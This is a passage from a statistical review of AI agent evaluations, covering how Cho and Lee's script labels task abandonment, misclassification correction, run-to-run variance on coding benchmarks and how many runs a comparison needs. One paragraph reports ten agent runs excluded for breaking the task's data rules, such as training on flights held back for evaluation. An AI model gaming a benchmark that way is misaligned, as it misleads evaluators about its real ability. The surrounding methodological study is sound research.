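Real crashes tend to be short and leave little behind, and the script uses those same signs to identify abandonment. For example, seven T4 runs crashed at about 32 seconds, among 13 runs of a ChatDev-style pipeline in which agents take turns at analysis, design and coding. The written rule would apparently label all seven as abandonment because of their duration, and probably their file count too. Cho and Lee recognised them as crashes because the agents had exited with an error code and produced no output, but the script doesn't check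 exit codes or output.

The pipeline isn't part of the pooled comparison, so these seven runs did not affect the odds ratio of 13.7. Cho and Lee also report that no run in any other arm crashed this way. But other kinds of crash could have gone unnoticed because the rule doesn't use exit codes. In the main text, they describe the codebook as using exit metadata, but duration is the only such metadata the script receives.

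The label may also affect measured quality. Cho and Lee exclude catastrophic infrastructure failures from their quality comparison for Sonnet 4.6 on T4. If they used the codebook to identify these failures, they may have excluded some weak but genuine attempts.

### When the rule was fixed

Cho and Lee committed the script before the pooled analysis, so they could not have adjusted it to fit the pooled results, but they may already have seen the runs and their scores. They had seen earlier results, which led them to drop the filter on file counts. In an abstract for ICML 2026, they wrote that a single agent abandons up to 70% of hard tasks. In the later paper, the figure is "up to half", and the highest Solo rate on T4 is 9 of 17, or 53%. The runs, the filter or the label must have changed between the two versions.

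Changes like these are normal in research and often improve it. But a rule that someone revised after looking at the data needs a test on new data. Cho and Lee could freeze the script and apply it to new runs.

### Why a kappa of 1 proves little

Cho and Lee note that agreement between raters is "trivially" perfect, with a kappa of 1, because their script is deterministic. They conclude that the remaining risk lies in the choice of thresholds. They are right about the agreement, but the script's criteria could also be wrong, since a deterministic script that labelled runs as abandonment based on the day they started would have a kappa of 1 too.

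Kappa measures whether raters apply a rule in the same way. It doesn't measure validity, which is whether the agents in the labeled runs really quit. A script can mislabel the same run every time. Changing the thresholds doesn't help if the script uses only score, duration and file count, because no combination of these can distinguish an agent that chose to stop after 40 seconds from one whose connection failed after 40 seconds. Calculating kappa between the script's labels and those of a person who has read the logs would help.

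### A label without the score

A program can label stopping from an agent's actions. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable software repair tasks and broke the environment in various ways, such as making the source folder read-only. For each fault, they wrote a card, hidden from the agent, that lists the errors and checks that would justify asking for help. A script compares the agent's commands and their output with the card. An agent that hands over the task before meeting the card's conditions counts as stopping too early. Whether the final code passes its tests is a separate measure.

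They also record whether the agent ended the run itself or hit a limit of either 80 steps or three replies in a row without a tool call. Recording the two limits separately would be better for a study of abandonment, because an agent that only writes text may have given up.

A label has to mean the same thing in every arm for its rates to be comparable. In one study, giving agents a tool for requesting human help cut the share of runs that exhausted their step budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. These two figures are comparable because running out of steps means the same thing with or without the tool. The study's label for an appropriate ending is harder to compare, because requesting help through the tool counts as appropriate and agents without the tool can't do it.

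For AgentRoom's ledger task, an evaluator could apply the three conditions for abandonment without the score:

- Every agent ended its own session, and the logs show no fault that forced it to.
- The last agent stopped with at least 10% of its budget left, which on T4 means before 540 seconds.
- The logs show no attempt at two or more of the task's eight required parts, such as the audit trail or fraud detection.

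The program should apply these to every run, whatever its score. In a pair, it should also record how each agent ended. If one agent quits and its partner finishes the work, the run is not an abandonment, but the table should show that an agent quit. An evaluator could then tell whether agents in a room quit less often or whether their partners finish the work when they quit.

The condition on required parts is similar to the LLM judge's mark for coverage of the specification, but it depends only on whether the agent attempted those parts, not on whether the code works. An evaluator worried about the overlap can also publish a count without this condition. That count will include agents that finished quickly, so it is an upper limit on the number of abandoned runs.

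### Checking the label by hand

Even a label based on logs needs checking against human labels. The evaluator takes a sample of runs, has two readers label each one from the transcript, and compares their agreed labels with the program's. This comparison gives the program's sensitivity, which is the share of real abandonments it detects, and its specificity, which is the share of other runs it does not label as abandoned.

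The sample has to cover both arms and include runs that the program did not label as abandonment, since otherwise nobody will find the abandonments it missed. AgentRoom's pool has only 225 runs, so it is simplest to read them all. At five minutes each, that takes one reader about 19 hours. In a larger study, the evaluator can read every labelled run and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results. If she reads one in three of the unlabelled runs, each abandonment she finds there counts as three.

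The readers should not know the score or the arm. The *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, which reviews research on pesticides and disease, warns that interviewers who know which people were exposed may question them differently, intentionally or not. Similarly, a reader who expects lone agents to give up may interpret a run as quitting when another reader would consider it a short attempt.

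Hiding the arm from readers is difficult here because a pair of agents leaves two transcripts full of messages to each other. The evaluator can give readers one agent's transcript at a time, with the messages and file claims removed, but some will still guess the arm. Afterwards, the evaluator should ask readers which arm they thought each run came from and publish how often they were right.

Cho and Lee inspected some runs by hand. They found no abandonment in ten AgentRoom runs, and a one-file skeleton in four of the six pipeline runs that hadn't crashed. These checks don't give the script's sensitivity or specificity in the Solo arm, where nearly all the labelled runs are.

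### When the errors differ between arms

Errors in a label do the most harm when they are more common in one group than the other. The European Food Safety Authority's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* calls such errors differential, and calls errors that are equally likely in both groups non-differential.

When error rates are the same in both groups, the difference between the groups usually looks smaller than it is. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* uses a hypothetical trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of the others respond, so the true odds ratio is 6. If the measurement had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in both groups, the observed rates would be 74% and 42%, and the odds ratio would fall to about 3.9.

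If a label's error rates differ between arms, it can show a difference in abandonment where none exists. Suppose 20 of the 100 lone runs and 20 of the 100 paired runs described earlier are real abandonments. In the lone arm, the label marks 24 runs as abandoned, including all 20 real abandonments and 4 runs where an agent made a full attempt in one poor file. In the paired arm, it marks only 10 runs, all of them real abandonments.

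| | Lone agents | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Real abandonments | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 100% |
| Runs with the label | 24 | 10 |

The observed odds ratio is (24/76) / (10/90), or about 2.8, but the true odds ratio is 1. More runs would make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

If the evaluator knows the error rates, she can correct for them. With a true rate θ, sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, the share of runs with the label is

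$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

and solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction when language models grade answers, using error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample. The correction works for any yes-or-no label. It gives (0.24 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.95 = 0.20 for the lone agents and 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 for the pairs, which removes the false difference between them.

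Reading transcripts from only one arm saves effort, but using those error rates for both arms makes the estimate worse in this example. With the lone agents' error rates, the corrected rate for pairs is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%, and the odds ratio rises from 2.8 to 4.5.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same thing in real data. A language model, Mistral Large, graded biology answers by two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower in the raw grades and 33 points lower after a correction that used the same error rates for both models. That correction ignored the fact that Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's.

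Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but it left the Rogan-Gladen estimate almost useless, with an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. The interval is so wide because the estimate divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for a worthless one. Dividing by a number near 0 magnifies small errors, and J was only 0.09 for Gemma 3. Fiedler advises evaluators to publish each model's J and the difference between the J values, and to weaken their claims if J is low or the difference is large. Evaluators measuring abandonment should do the same for each arm.

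False positives matter more when abandonment is rare. In simulations of vaccine studies, *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* found little or no bias when specificity was perfect and sensitivity was imperfect but equal in both groups. When specificity was 99%, the estimated odds ratio was typically 8 to 38% too high, which made the vaccines look less effective. If 5% of the runs in an arm are real abandonments, mislabelling 1% of the other runs as abandoned raises the count by 19%.

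Labelling errors seem unlikely to explain the result on T4. If pairs really abandoned as often as lone agents with the same model, the script must have missed about 17 of 20 abandonments in the AgentRoom arm. If the errors were all in the Solo arm, about 23 of its 27 abandonment labels must be wrong. Lone agents therefore probably did leave more tasks abandoned than pairs. The evidence that coordination made the difference is much weaker, because a spare agent alone could bring the expected count down to about 8, only five more than the 3 that Cho and Lee counted.

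## How much do identical runs differ, and how many are needed to compare two agents?

Even with perfect labels, an evaluator who repeats a comparison gets different numbers. To tell a real difference between two agents from chance, she needs to know how much a single agent's results vary across identical runs.

### Ten rounds of 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word). They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are real GitHub issues, for a total of 60,000 runs.

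One round through all 500 tasks gives one pass@1 score. Over ten rounds, the standard deviation of this score was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, as expected from ten rounds with this much noise. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature 0 solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst round and 25.2% in its best, so two teams that each ran it once could publish scores five points apart.

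The standard deviation is only 1.5 points because averaging over 500 tasks cancels most of the luck on individual tasks. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance of one result is p(1 − p), and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If luck on one task is independent of luck on another, the variance of the average score is the mean variance per task divided by 500. A standard deviation of 1.5 points then implies a variance of about 0.11 per task (0.015² × 500), so two rounds by the same agent would disagree on about 22% of the tasks, or 110 of the 500.

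SWE-bench Verified has since lost credibility as a measure of ability. OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 that found faulty tests, and Epoch AI's page "SWE-bench Verified" has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September. These faults undermine the averages more than the spread, because all ten rounds used the same tests. They could still have raised or lowered the spread somewhat. A test that rejects every solution hides any variation on that task, while a test that accepts only one of several correct solutions adds some.

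### Fifty-two runs of one task

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) repeated a single task far more often. The agent has to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score is the AUC, which is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The starting program scores 0.7148. Combining three scaffolds with two models gave six agents, and each made 52 runs.

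The median standard deviation in AUC across runs of the same agent was 0.0107. The six agents' average AUCs ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a gap of 0.0095. Runs of the same agent therefore varied more than the agents differed from each other. Scoring noise can't explain this, because a million flights are enough to measure AUC to within about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program reproduced its score to within about 0.0002.

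Because runs vary so much, comparing two agents on only a few runs often gives the wrong winner. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairs of agents running on the same model, checking the average of every possible set of three runs from one agent against the average of every possible set of three from the other. Depending on the pair, the agent with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28 to 44% of these comparisons, while random guessing would pick the wrong agent 50% of the time.

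These figures exclude ten of the 312 runs because the agent broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on flights reserved for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Including them raises the median standard deviation to 0.0133 and barely changes the gap between averages, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exclusion.

These figures come from one task, and they change even with the test data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the standard deviation fell to 0.0060 and the gap between the averages fell to 0.0021, which made the agents even harder to rank.

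A few runs are enough for a team that only wants one better flight model, but not for a team choosing between scaffolds. Keeping the best rule-abiding result of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst agents.

Runs in this experiment that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, but low use did not mean that an agent had abandoned the task. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still carried out all 40 of the experiments they were allowed, using methods that needed less computation.

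### Tasks that flip between runs

Smaller benchmarks show the same instability task by task. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 16 coding scenarios, each with two simulated users. Of the 32 scenario-user pairs, 15 passed the formal checks every time, one failed every time, and 16 gave mixed results. Yet the benchmark's overall quality index, an average of six measures on a scale from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94.

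Podivilov and colleagues take that low figure as evidence that a compact benchmark can be stable. That may be true of the index, but their counts imply that two runs would give different results on about a quarter of the combinations. A plain pass rate over the 32 combinations would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, four times what is typical for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Explyt, the company behind the benchmark, tests its own coding agent on it every night, so the difference affects what the company can detect.

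Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, tried to measure how often tasks flip between pass and fail, using data from another experiment. Their agents worked on 50 web projects, each with 20 tasks in a fixed order, at temperature 0. In one condition, a simulated user gave the agent feedback after a failed first attempt. Yang and colleagues reason that this feedback can't affect first attempts, so any difference in first attempts between the conditions must be noise. Between conditions, 113 of 980 tasks flipped with MiniMax M2.7 and 104 of 820 with GLM-5.

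The reasoning holds for the first task in a project but not for the later ones. An agent that fails a task twice has to skip the rest of the project, so if feedback helps it pass task 3 on the second attempt, it gets a first attempt at task 4 that it would otherwise have missed. The feedback therefore causes some of the flips. On the other hand, tasks skipped in both conditions count as agreement, which hides instability.

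The projects where neither condition used feedback give cleaner evidence. On one of them, a Next.js project, the agent solved 50% of the tasks within two attempts in one condition and none in the other. One early failure can cause a gap this large if it blocks every later task, so counting the project's 20 tasks as 20 independent results would make the evidence seem much stronger than it is.

Newer models are not clearly more repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, each run five times on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. It reports low outcome consistency for all of them, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same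 research, suggests that large models are less consistent because they have more ways to solve a task. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

Identical runs vary in cost as well as success. In an earlier, broader part of their work, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each agent three times, and the most expensive run typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. A budget based on one trial run may therefore cut off a normal run of the same agent.

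### Longer tasks

Agents do worse on longer tasks, but it's less clear that their runs become less repeatable. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models three times each on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. In the simpler of their two scaffolds, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. The drop varied with the kind of work. With partial credit, coding scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing scores fell from 0.74 to 0.71.

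Khanal and colleagues also report a "variance amplification factor", which compares the variance on longer tasks with the variance on shorter ones. It is above 2.3 for the four strongest models. The formula takes the variance over tasks, not over repeated runs of one task, so despite its name, the factor does not show whether identical runs differ more on longer tasks.

Most of the reported 2.49-fold increase in variance on longer tasks also follows from the pass rates. The variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it rises as a high pass rate falls towards 50%. DeepSeek V3 passed 93.3% of runs on shorter tasks and 83.2% on longer ones. Those rates alone give variances of 0.063 and 0.140, a ratio of about 2.2. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more because an early difference has more time to grow, but they didn't test this either.

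In *Beyond pass@1*, the share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before the agent had completed the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Some of those agents may have abandoned the task, but others may have hit the token limit or been stopped by a program for repeating the same action.

### Why identical runs differ

The most obvious cause of differences between identical runs is sampling, the random choice of each word. Setting the temperature to 0 turns sampling off, but in the SWE-bench experiment the standard deviation was then unchanged in two of the six combinations of model and scaffold and higher in the other four. Ten rounds are too few to show that the increase is real, but there is no sign of a reduction. Temperature 0 can also make an agent much worse: the score of the model DeepSWE-preview, in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, dropped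 from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Runs still differ at temperature 0, partly because computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server that handles many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. The effect is tiny, but when two candidate words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks.

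After that, the two runs have different texts to continue. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, the agent was asked to add a method to Paginator, a part of the Django web framework that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code."

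The first agent then searched a single file, while the second searched the whole directory, so their first commands returned different text. The first agent put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

The example shows how a small difference can spread, though one pair of runs can't show that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome. The first agent had found the right file and could still have succeeded. To test whether the wording mattered, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates.

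Such early splits are normal. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent typically diverged at token 5 with ordinary sampling and at token 56 with temperature 0. In both settings, the split generally came within about the first 1% of a run that lasted thousands of tokens.

The environment adds differences of its own. Yang and colleagues found three examples in their logs:

- A web server took longer to start in one run, so the agent's first request failed and it went looking for a bug.
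- A slow connection pushed a step past the scaffold's 60-second limit.
- The computer listed files in a different order, and the agent edited a different file first.

They conclude that the variation comes from tool use, not from the model's sampling. The logs show that the environment contributed, but its share can't be determined from them because rounding in the model's arithmetic also contributed.

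With a hosted model, the company that serves it can also change the software, the hardware or the model itself between runs. Podivilov and colleagues got an average quality index of 67.3 when they ran GLM-5.1 on their own machines, and 60.6 when they ran it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. The gap is about seven times the standard deviation between repeated runs, which suggests that a model's name alone doesn't determine how it behaves. But they ran only one evaluation through OpenRouter, and it passed a larger share of the formal checks (80.6% against 72.5%), so the comparison would need repeating.

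More runs don't average out drift if all of one arm's runs are on Monday and all of the other's are on Tuesday. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared GLM-5.3 with its smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, on consecutive days. They found no drift within the GLM-5.3 runs, whose first and second halves had the same average to four decimal places. Alternating between the arms throughout is a simpler protection.

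The order of tasks matters for the same reason. In a pilot, Khanal and colleagues used three models with a free daily allowance. The allowance ran out after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated the models' apparent pass rates by up to 15%. Running the tasks in random order would have spread the missing runs evenly across short and long tasks.

Machine resources are the least studied of these causes. A command that normally finishes can time out on a busy processor. If the budget is in minutes, as in AgentRoom, a slow machine also gives the agent time for fewer steps. Two agents that share a machine may slow each other down. None of these experiments measured the size of these effects. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept machine resources from favouring any agent by using identical machines and running every agent on each.

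An evaluator can leave some of this variation in. Customers will also meet busy servers and slow connections, so a spread measured without them would understate how much customers' results vary. But she does have to prevent anything that affects one agent's runs more than the other's.

### Runs needed to compare average scores

Suppose each arm gets n repeats and scores within an arm have standard deviation s. The average of n repeats has a standard error, or typical distance from the true average, of $s/\sqrt{n}$. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$.

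The evaluator calls a difference real if it exceeds $z_a$ standard errors. With $z_a = 1.96$, she will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time when none exists. She also wants a good chance of noticing a true difference d. If d were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short of the threshold half the time. To have an 80% chance of clearing it, which is called 80% power, d must be larger by another $z_b = 0.84$ standard errors. This gives

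$$d = (z_a + z_b)\, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{2(z_a + z_b)^2 s^2}{d^2}$$

For SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation between runs, s, is typically 1.5 points. To detect a gain of 2 points, the number of runs needed per agent, n, is 2 × 2.8² × 1.5² / 2², or 8.8, which rounds up to 9. Halving the gain quadruples n before rounding, so detecting a gain of 1 point requires 35.3, which rounds up to 36. Bjarnason and colleagues publish the same numbers.

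Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use nearly the same formula, but round 2(z_a + z_b)² up from 15.7 to 16. In the table, a repeat means a full round of 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified and one run for the flight task.

| Comparison | Standard deviation | Difference | Repeats per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, gain of 2 points | 1.5 | 2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, gain of 1 point | 1.5 | 1 | 36 |
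| Flight task, GLM-5.3 against GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0104 | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Flight task, best against worst scaffold on GLM-5.3 | 0.0104 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Flight task, best against worst scaffold on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0104 | 0.0039 | 113 |

Nine rounds of 500 tasks require 4,500 runs per agent, and 36 rounds require 18,000, so it's unsurprising that most published comparisons stop at one round. But with one round per agent, a comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more (2.8 × 1.5 × √2), and many claimed improvements are smaller.

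On the flight task, GLM-5.3 beat its smaller version by 0.0091 on average, a difference of more than seven standard errors with about 150 runs of each. With only one run of each, the smaller model would still have come out ahead 28% of the time.

The formula treats s as known, but the evaluator has to estimate it, and a few runs give a poor estimate. Allowing for this by using the t distribution instead of the normal adds about one repeat per arm, so 9 becomes 10. Bjarnason and colleagues list one round per agent as enough to detect a 5-point difference when s is 0.7, but s can't be estimated from one round, so this works only if someone has already measured s for the same agents and tasks.

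The evaluator should choose the difference d before seeing any results, and it should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. The gaps for the flight task weren't chosen this way, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out. They picked the widest gap they had observed on each model. The widest of several observed gaps tends to be larger than the true one, so the real comparisons may need even more runs.

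Repeated runs also don't measure how agents perform on tasks outside the benchmark. With enough rounds, an evaluator could show that one agent beats another by half a point on these 500 tasks, but the order could still reverse on 500 others.

A comparison is less precise when its runs are split unequally between the two arms. AgentRoom's quality comparison for Sonnet 4.6 on T4, the ledger task, has 32 Solo runs and 14 AgentRoom runs. The standard error depends on 1/32 + 1/14, so these 46 runs give the same precision as about 39 runs split equally. By the formula, they have 80% power only for differences of at least 0.9 standard deviations.

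### Runs needed to compare abandonment rates

Abandonment is a yes-or-no outcome, so its variance follows from its rate. If the rates in the two arms are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the variances are $p_1(1-p_1)$ and $p_2(1-p_2)$. Their sum takes the place of $2s^2$:

$$n = \frac{(z_a + z_b)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Suppose an agent working alone abandons 30% of its runs, and the evaluator wants to know whether a partner cuts this to 10%. The variances are 0.21 and 0.09, and the difference is 0.20. The formula gives 2.8² × 0.30 / 0.04, or 58.8, so she needs about 59 runs in each arm. If the partner cuts the rate to 5%, the variances are 0.21 and 0.0475, the difference is 0.25, and she needs about 33.

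These counts are somewhat too low, because the normal approximation is rough when one arm has only two or three abandonments. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small counts, requires about 72 runs per arm for the drop to 10% and 43 for the drop to 5%. All these figures are for independent runs with the same chance of abandonment within each arm.

Most agent evaluations are far smaller. With five runs per arm, a difference is significant at the 5% level under Fisher's test only if one arm has at least four more abandonments than the other. AgentRoom's strata outside T4 are about this size, so they could show only a near-total difference.

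T4 is better suited to this comparison. Across its three models, Cho and Lee's script labelled 27 of 85 Solo runs (32%) and 3 of 55 AgentRoom runs (5%) as abandonment. These rates are close to those in the example that needs 33 runs per arm, or 43 with Fisher's test. Both arms have more runs than that in total, but each model has only 17 runs in one of its arms. A test with good power for a difference of this size therefore has to combine the models.

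## How precisely can a few runs estimate variance and abandonment rates?

A few runs give a rough estimate of an agent's average score and a much rougher estimate of how much its scores vary between runs. AgentRoom's two main claims depend on standard deviations from as few as 14 runs and on abandonment counts as low as zero, so the possible error in these figures matters.

### An interval for a standard deviation

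For n scores with average $\bar x$, the sample variance is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

and its square root, s, is the estimated standard deviation. Dividing by n − 1 makes up for the fact that scores lie closer to their own average than to the true one. With three runs, dividing by n would make the variance a third too small on average.

If the scores are independent and normally distributed with true variance σ², then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It falls between that distribution's 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles 95% of the time. Solving for σ gives a 95% interval:

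$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

Both limits are multiples of s, and the multiples depend only on the number of runs.

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.3 × s |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.9 × s |
| 10 | 0.69 × s | 1.8 × s |
| 20 | 0.76 × s | 1.5 × s |
| 52 | 0.84 × s | 1.2 × s |

In the invented web-service example, the three finished runs scored 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so s is 0.05. The interval for the true standard deviation goes from 0.026 to 0.31. An agent with a standard deviation of 0.026 is very steady and one with 0.31 is erratic, and three runs are too few to tell which this agent is.

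Ten runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation, but still an imprecise one. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated each standard deviation on SWE-bench Verified from ten rounds, so a measured value of 1.5 points is consistent with a true value anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7. Their twelve configurations of model, scaffold and temperature had standard deviations from 0.7 to 1.8 points, but chance alone could explain that spread. Bartlett's test, which compares several variances at once, gives a p-value of about 0.3 on the published figures, so all twelve configurations could have the same standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

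The interval depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. This is reasonable for a score averaged over 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found no significant departure from normality in 11 of their 12 sets of ten rounds, though they note that ten values are too few for a sensitive test. Quality scores from single runs are often far from normal. Adding runs doesn't correct the interval, because at any number of runs the precision of s depends on how common extreme scores are.

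### Bootstrapping three runs

Three scores are too few for the bootstrap, although it seems to avoid the assumption of normality. The method draws new samples from the observed scores with replacement, recalculates s for each, and takes the middle 95% of those values as the interval.

Bootstrapping three scores gives 27 equally likely samples. If the scores are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, three of the samples contain the same score three times and have a standard deviation of zero. The largest standard deviation, 0.058, comes from samples such as 0.75, 0.75 and 0.85. The bootstrap interval for the standard deviation is therefore 0 to 0.058, while the chi-square interval reaches 0.31.

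With any three scores, the bootstrap's upper limit is at most 15% above s, because no resample can contain a score outside the observed range. If the agent fails badly in one run out of ten, three runs will usually include no such failure, and then no resample will include one either.

Drawing more bootstrap resamples doesn't make up for a small dataset. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 10,000 for each simulated dataset, and the bootstrap intervals for pass rates were still too narrow when the datasets were small.

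### Pooling over many tasks

What does help is combining information from many tasks. If task i has $n_i$ runs and a sample variance of $s_i^2$, the pooled variance is

$$s_p^2=\frac{\sum_i (n_i-1)\,s_i^2}{\sum_i (n_i-1)}$$

Each task run three times contributes two degrees of freedom, so fifty tasks have 100, and the interval narrows to between 0.88 and 1.16 times the pooled standard deviation. This gives a fairly precise estimate of the typical task's run-to-run variation, but the estimate for any single task is still imprecise because it rests on only three runs.

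The evaluator should average the tasks' variances and then take the square root. Averaging the standard deviations instead gives an answer that is too low, by about 11% with three normally distributed scores per task. The pooled value is an average over tasks, so it may not describe any of them well. If half the tasks have a standard deviation of 0 and the other half 0.20, the pooled value is 0.14.

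With many tasks, the bootstrap works again if it resamples whole tasks, keeping all of each task's runs. It doesn't require normally distributed scores, because 50 tasks are enough to estimate the variation between tasks directly from the data.

### Comparing the spread of two arms

On the ledger task with Sonnet 4.6, Cho and Lee report a standard deviation of 0.222 for 32 Solo runs and 0.140 for 14 AgentRoom runs. They give no interval or test for the difference. The 95% chi-square intervals calculated from these figures overlap, running from 0.178 to 0.295 for Solo and from 0.101 to 0.226 for AgentRoom.

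Two estimates can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap slightly. The standard way to compare them is an F test on the ratio of the two sample variances. Here the ratio is (0.222/0.140)², or about 2.5. With these numbers of runs, it would have to reach about 2.8 to be significant at the 5% level, and the p-value is about 0.08. The data are consistent with anything from a 59% reduction in standard deviation to a 6% increase.

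Cho and Lee also give rounded values of 0.23 and 0.14 for a slightly larger pool. If that pool has the same 33 and 17 runs as their abandonment count, the p-value drops to about 0.04. Even then, rounding alone could put it anywhere between 0.02 and 0.07, so the Sonnet result is borderline.

The standard deviation also fell with the other two models, from 0.25 to 0.17 with Haiku 4.5 and from 0.27 to 0.15 with GPT-5.4. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios of standard deviations for all three models, weighted by precision, gives a reduction of about 37%, with a 95% interval of 17 to 52%. This calculation uses the run counts from the quality comparison and assumes normally distributed scores. If that assumption were sound, the lower spread would be well established on this task.

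With fewer runs per arm, only large differences in standard deviation are statistically significant. With three runs in each arm, the larger standard deviation has to be at least 6.2 times the smaller. The required ratio falls to 3.1 with five runs and 2 with ten.

### Scores with two peaks

Scores from a task that agents sometimes abandon tend to have two peaks, a high one for finished work and a low one for stubs. Suppose two arms have 20 runs each, and every run scores 0.8 if the agent finishes and 0.1 if it quits. Agents quit in four runs of one arm and one run of the other. The standard deviations are 0.29 and 0.16, a larger gap than in the Sonnet comparison. Three tests give very different answers:

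| Test | What it compares | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| F test | Variances, assuming normal scores | 0.01 |
| Brown-Forsythe | Average distance from the arm's median | 0.16 |
| Permutation | The observed ratio of variances with the ratios after random reshuffling | 0.34 |

Four quits in one arm and one in the other are weak evidence that the arms differ, and the permutation test correctly reflects that. It shuffles the 40 scores between the arms many times and counts how often the variances differ at least as much as in the real data. The F test gives a false positive because a few rare low scores have a large effect on the variance, which doesn't happen when scores are normally distributed.

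When scores take only two values and the samples are large, the F test gives too many false alarms if the less common score makes up less than about 21% of the runs, and too few if it makes up more.

The Brown-Forsythe test replaces each score with its distance from the median of its arm and then compares the average distances. This makes it less sensitive to the shape of the score distribution, but also somewhat less powerful. The permutation test doesn't assume a particular shape, but it does assume that the arms are interchangeable if their spreads are equal. When the averages differ, the evaluator should first subtract each arm's median from its scores, which makes the test approximate.

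Cho and Lee's trial with Gemini 3 Flash shows why the choice of test matters. Over five runs in each arm, the standard deviation was 0.266 for lone agents and 0.056 for pairs, and an F test gives a p-value of about 0.01. But two of the five lone agents abandoned the task and none of the pairs did, and Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.44. Most of the apparent evidence for a difference in spread comes from treating the two abandoned runs as draws from a normal distribution.

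The Brown-Forsythe and permutation tests both need individual scores, so readers can't run them using only published means and standard deviations. Publishing every run's score takes little space and lets readers run both tests.

### Variance of pass-or-fail results

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the average result is p, the probability of passing. The average squared result is also p, because squaring 1 or 0 doesn't change it. Variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so it equals p − p², or p(1 − p).

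With c passes in m runs, putting c/m in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average, for the same reason as before. The unbiased estimate is

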